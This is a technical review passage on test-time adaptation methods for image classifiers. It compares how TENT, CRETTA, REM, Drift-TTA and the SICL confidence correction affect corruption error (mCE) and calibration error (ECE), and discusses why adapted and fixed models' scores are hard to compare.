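Han, Yang and Kim (2026) report both mCE and ECE in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*. They used Wide ResNets, which contain batch normalisation, and computed ECE with 10 bins. They computed mCE relative to the unadapted network instead of AlexNet, so the unadapted network scores 100. The next table shows results at severity 5. TinyImageNet-C is a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet. Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions as if they were correct labels.

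| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C: mCE | ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-C: mCE | ECE (%) | TinyImageNet-C: mCE | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 10.18 | 100.0 | 17.71 | 100.0 | 16.17 |
| New statistics only | 87.4 | 4.85 | 86.6 | 8.32 | 94.4 | 13.66 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 84.9 | 10.10 | 93.3 | 23.81 | 99.4 | 30.95 |
| TENT | 73.9 | 5.49 | 78.9 | 8.93 | 94.0 | 13.82 |
| CRETTA | 71.3 | 4.15 | 78.4 | 7.99 | 93.2 | 13.52 |

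TENT lowers both mCE and ECE on all three test sets compared with the unadapted network. The improvement in calibration comes from the new statistics; entropy minimisation then lowers mCE further but slightly raises ECE. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, it lowers the mCE by another 13.5 points and raises the ECE by 0.64 points. Pseudo-labelling harms calibration much more, nearly doubling the ECE on TinyImageNet-C while hardly changing the mCE.

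CRETTA is the researchers' own method. It works with a quantity called energy, which is low when the network's logits are high overall:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

CRETTA pairs each test image with a stored image, usually from the training set, and measures how much each image's energy has changed from its value in a frozen copy of the original network. It updates the network to lower the test image's energy relative to the stored image's, and makes weaker updates once that relative energy has fallen below its original value. The network then scores corrupted images as more like its training data, but the method doesn't directly reward a confident choice between classes.

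Removing CRETTA's comparison with stored images raised its ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 7.99% to 11.61%, which is worse than TENT's. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, CRETTA was about as accurate as TENT (37.1% against 37.4%), but its ECE was 4.43%, compared with 7.75% for TENT. CRETTA needed about four times as much computation as TENT in the CIFAR tests.

### Experiments in which error fell and ECE rose

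*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) found a clear conflict between error and calibration on ImageNet-C. The researchers adapted a Vision Transformer to the 15 corruption types one after another, all at severity 5, without resetting it in between.

| Adaptation | Error (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 5.3 |
| TENT | 51.0 | 12.6 |
| SAR, which ignores unreliable images | 45.2 | 10.3 |
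| ViDA, which trains added modules with a second copy of the network | 43.4 | 14.6 |
| Ranked entropy minimisation (REM) | 39.2 | 8.7 |

Every method lowered the error and raised the ECE. These results probably differ from the Wide ResNet results for two reasons. This transformer has no stored batch statistics to replace, so adaptation skips the step that improved calibration in the Wide ResNets. It was also fairly well calibrated before adaptation, so its ECE had more room to rise than to fall.

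REM reduces entropy more gradually. It masks the parts of an image that get the most attention in the transformer, for example 10% and then 20% of the image. Masking more of the object normally makes predictions less accurate and less certain. REM trains the predictions for heavily masked versions to resemble those for lightly masked ones, and adds a penalty whenever a less masked version has the higher entropy. Its error was 11.8 points lower than TENT's and its ECE was 3.9 points lower, but the ECE was still higher than the unadapted network's. Adaptation took about twice as long as with TENT.

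*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured calibration while TENT adapted a network to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Calibration error tripled between the start and end of the run because the network grew more overconfident, even though the type of corruption stayed the same. ECE can therefore keep rising as updates accumulate, which a single average over the run would hide. The experiment didn't track accuracy, so it doesn't show whether classification error rose too.

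### Drift-TTA and the direction of the error

The newest results, from October 2026, cover transformers and the vision-language model CLIP. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) compared their method, Drift-TTA, with PEA and BITTA at severity 5. PEA adjusts the network's internal values to match statistics from the original training data, and BITTA includes entropy minimisation. The arrows in the next table point from the unadapted network's result to the adapted network's.

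| Network | Test set | Adaptation | Error (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10-C | PEA | 23.5 → 16.3 | 13.5 → 11.4 |
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-100-C | PEA | 38.4 → 24.3 | 10.1 → 18.0 |
| Vision Transformer | CIFAR-100-C | Drift-TTA, online | 38.4 → 21.8 | 10.1 → 8.1 |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet-C | PEA | 44.5 → 35.5 | 11.5 → 33.4 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10-C | BITTA | 38.8 → 25.2 | 4.9 → 13.6 |
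| CLIP | CIFAR-100-C | BITTA | 64.2 → 57.4 | 6.3 → 14.7 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100-C | Drift-TTA, online | 64.2 → 51.2 | 6.3 → 5.0 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-C | BITTA | 74.3 → 68.1 | 4.1 → 18.0 |

PEA and BITTA lowered error in all six comparisons and raised ECE in five.

Overconfidence does not fully explain the rise in ECE under PEA. On foggy ImageNet-C images, the network adapted with PEA was right 72.9% of the time, so overconfidence could contribute at most 27.1 points to its ECE, even if the network had given every label 100% confidence. The measured ECE was 40.0%, so at least 12.9 points came from labels with too little confidence. The same calculation shows that the unadapted transformer was already underconfident in fog, with an accuracy of 65.7% and an ECE of 48.1%.

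Drift-TTA trains small added modules before the test. For each picture, it records the average internal values after every block of the network and trains the modules to bring the values for a corrupted copy closer to those for the clean original. Another version learns from pairs of mildly and heavily corrupted pictures, without clean ones. The online variant uses entropy minimisation only to set how strongly each module acts. It resets these strengths after every batch, so overconfidence can't build up over a long run as it can with TENT.

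On CIFAR-100-C, the online variant improved both measures. On ImageNet-C, Drift-TTA lowered the transformer's error from 44.5% to about 40%, but every version raised ECE above the unadapted network's, to between 13.0% and 17.8%.

The entropy step's effect also depended on the network. With modules trained on clean originals, it lowered the transformer's ECE on ImageNet-C from 17.8% to 13.0% but raised CLIP's from 4.5% to 12.9%. Making predictions more certain can correct a network whose confidence is too low, but it can also make a network overconfident if its confidence was already about right.

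These results need some caution because Sabour and colleagues used a single random seed. For each corruption type, they also trained a separate set of modules on the other 14 types, so the modules tested on Gaussian noise had been trained on shot noise and impulse noise, which look similar. In another test, however, one set of modules trained on all 15 types improved accuracy on the four extra types in the benchmark.

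### Correcting confidence without changing the labels

CRETTA and REM change how the network adapts. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* instead proposes a correction called style invariance as a correctness likelihood (SICL), which replaces only the confidence and leaves the adaptation method unchanged. SICL is based on the idea that a reliable label should stay the same under changes to a picture's style, such as its overall colour and contrast, but should change when the picture's content is destroyed.

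For each test image, SICL works as follows:

1. Record the label that the adapted network predicts.
2. Take the values in the network's first layer and randomly change each channel's mean and standard deviation, which mostly affects style. Do this 20 times and run the rest of the network on each version.
3. Compute the share of these versions that get the original label.
4. Make another set of versions that keep each channel's mean and standard deviation but add noise to the pattern within it, which damages the content. Compute the share that still get the original label.
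5. Multiply the first share by 1 minus the second. The result is the new confidence.

Suppose a network labels a picture "cat", and gives the same label to 18 of 20 style versions and 2 of 20 damaged versions. The confidence is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If adaptation has ruined the network so that it labels everything "cat", all 20 versions in each set get that label, and the confidence is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Softmax could give the same label a confidence close to 1.

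Like temperature scaling, SICL leaves mCE unchanged. For a ResNet-50 adapted with TENT on CIFAR-10-C, SICL gave an average ECE of 6.4%. A temperature fitted on clean validation images gave 22.7%, dropout gave 16.3%, and PseudoCal, which fits a temperature on blended test images, gave 9.4%. SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 combinations of network, adaptation method and test. One exception was the same network adapted with SAR, where PseudoCal's ECE was 5.2% and SICL's was 7.5%.

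The paper's formula averages the ECE of each batch. Sampling noise raises these values, so they aren't comparable with an ECE computed on a whole test set. SICL also requires many extra runs through most of the network for every picture. Agreement between versions doesn't prove that a label is right, so if a dog looks like a cat in every style, SICL can still assign high confidence to the wrong label.

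### Conditions in which adaptation raises the error

Adaptation can do harm in some conditions even when it helps on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods in all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C, with a Wide ResNet and batches of 200 images. They measured accuracy but not ECE.

TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so entropy minimisation added only about one point. At severity 5, TENT raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Its gains averaged 28 points on noise corruptions but only 5 on weather corruptions.

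Each method did worse than the unadapted network in six or seven conditions. These were mild forms of brightness, fog, contrast and defocus blur, on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. There was little damage to correct, and statistics from 200 images are less precise than those from the whole training set.

The third method, EATA, minimises entropy only on images that the model classifies with fair certainty and that are unlike earlier ones. Its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of 0.09 points, which suggests that its filter left few images to learn from. EATA also scored almost exactly the same as new statistics alone in Han, Yang and Kim's CIFAR-10-C tests.

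Harm in easy conditions can have a large effect on mCE when the unadapted network is the baseline, because each corruption's error is divided by the baseline's error on that corruption. Averaged over all severities of CIFAR-10-C, Han, Yang and Kim found that new statistics raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.1% but gave an mCE of 101.5, which is worse than the 100 for no adaptation. For example, if error rises from 5% to 7% on brightness and falls from 30% to 20% on noise, the average error drops from 17.5% to 13.5%, but the two corruption errors relative to the baseline are 140 and 67, and their mean is 103.

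### Why an adapted model's mCE is not comparable with a fixed model's

A fixed network labels each corrupted image on its own, while an adapted network also uses other images with the same corruption, and often the same severity, before or during labeling. The adapted network's mCE therefore measures how well it adjusts to a corruption, whereas ordinary mCE measures how well a network handles one without preparation.

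Schneider and colleagues argue that the adapted score is often more realistic, because a car in a sandstorm receives many images with the same corruption. They propose reporting it as a separate measure. In their tests, ResNet-50 scored 62.2 when it could use all 50,000 images of a condition before labeling any of them. A car can't wait that long, so the score of 65.0 with batches of eight images is closer to what it could achieve.

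The best batch size also depends on the method. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests with batches of 32, 128 and 512 images, using new statistics alone worked better as batches grew, but TENT's accuracy did not rise steadily. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates. With 10,000 images, TENT makes 313 updates in batches of 32 and 20 in batches of 512.

The order of the images also matters. Han, Na and Hwang tested TENT on a stream that mixed all 15 corruption types. At severity 3, TENT raised a transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%, but at severity 5 it lowered accuracy from 29.9% to 24.1%. When they presented the corruptions one after another, pseudo-labelling worked well on the first nine types, then failed on fog, the tenth, with an error of 93.8%. It never recovered, and its error on brightness, normally one of the easiest types, was 98.5%. A different order, or a reset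 after each type, could have produced a very different average.

Batches can also contain an uneven mix of classes, as when a motorway camera records mostly cars. The new statistics then reflect the cars as well as the weather. In Han, Yang and Kim's CIFAR-100-C tests, TENT's accuracy was 63.9% when the classes were well mixed and 46.7% when a few classes dominated each batch. A fixed network gives each image the same label and confidence whatever batch it is in, so its mCE and ECE don't depend on how the tester arranges the images.
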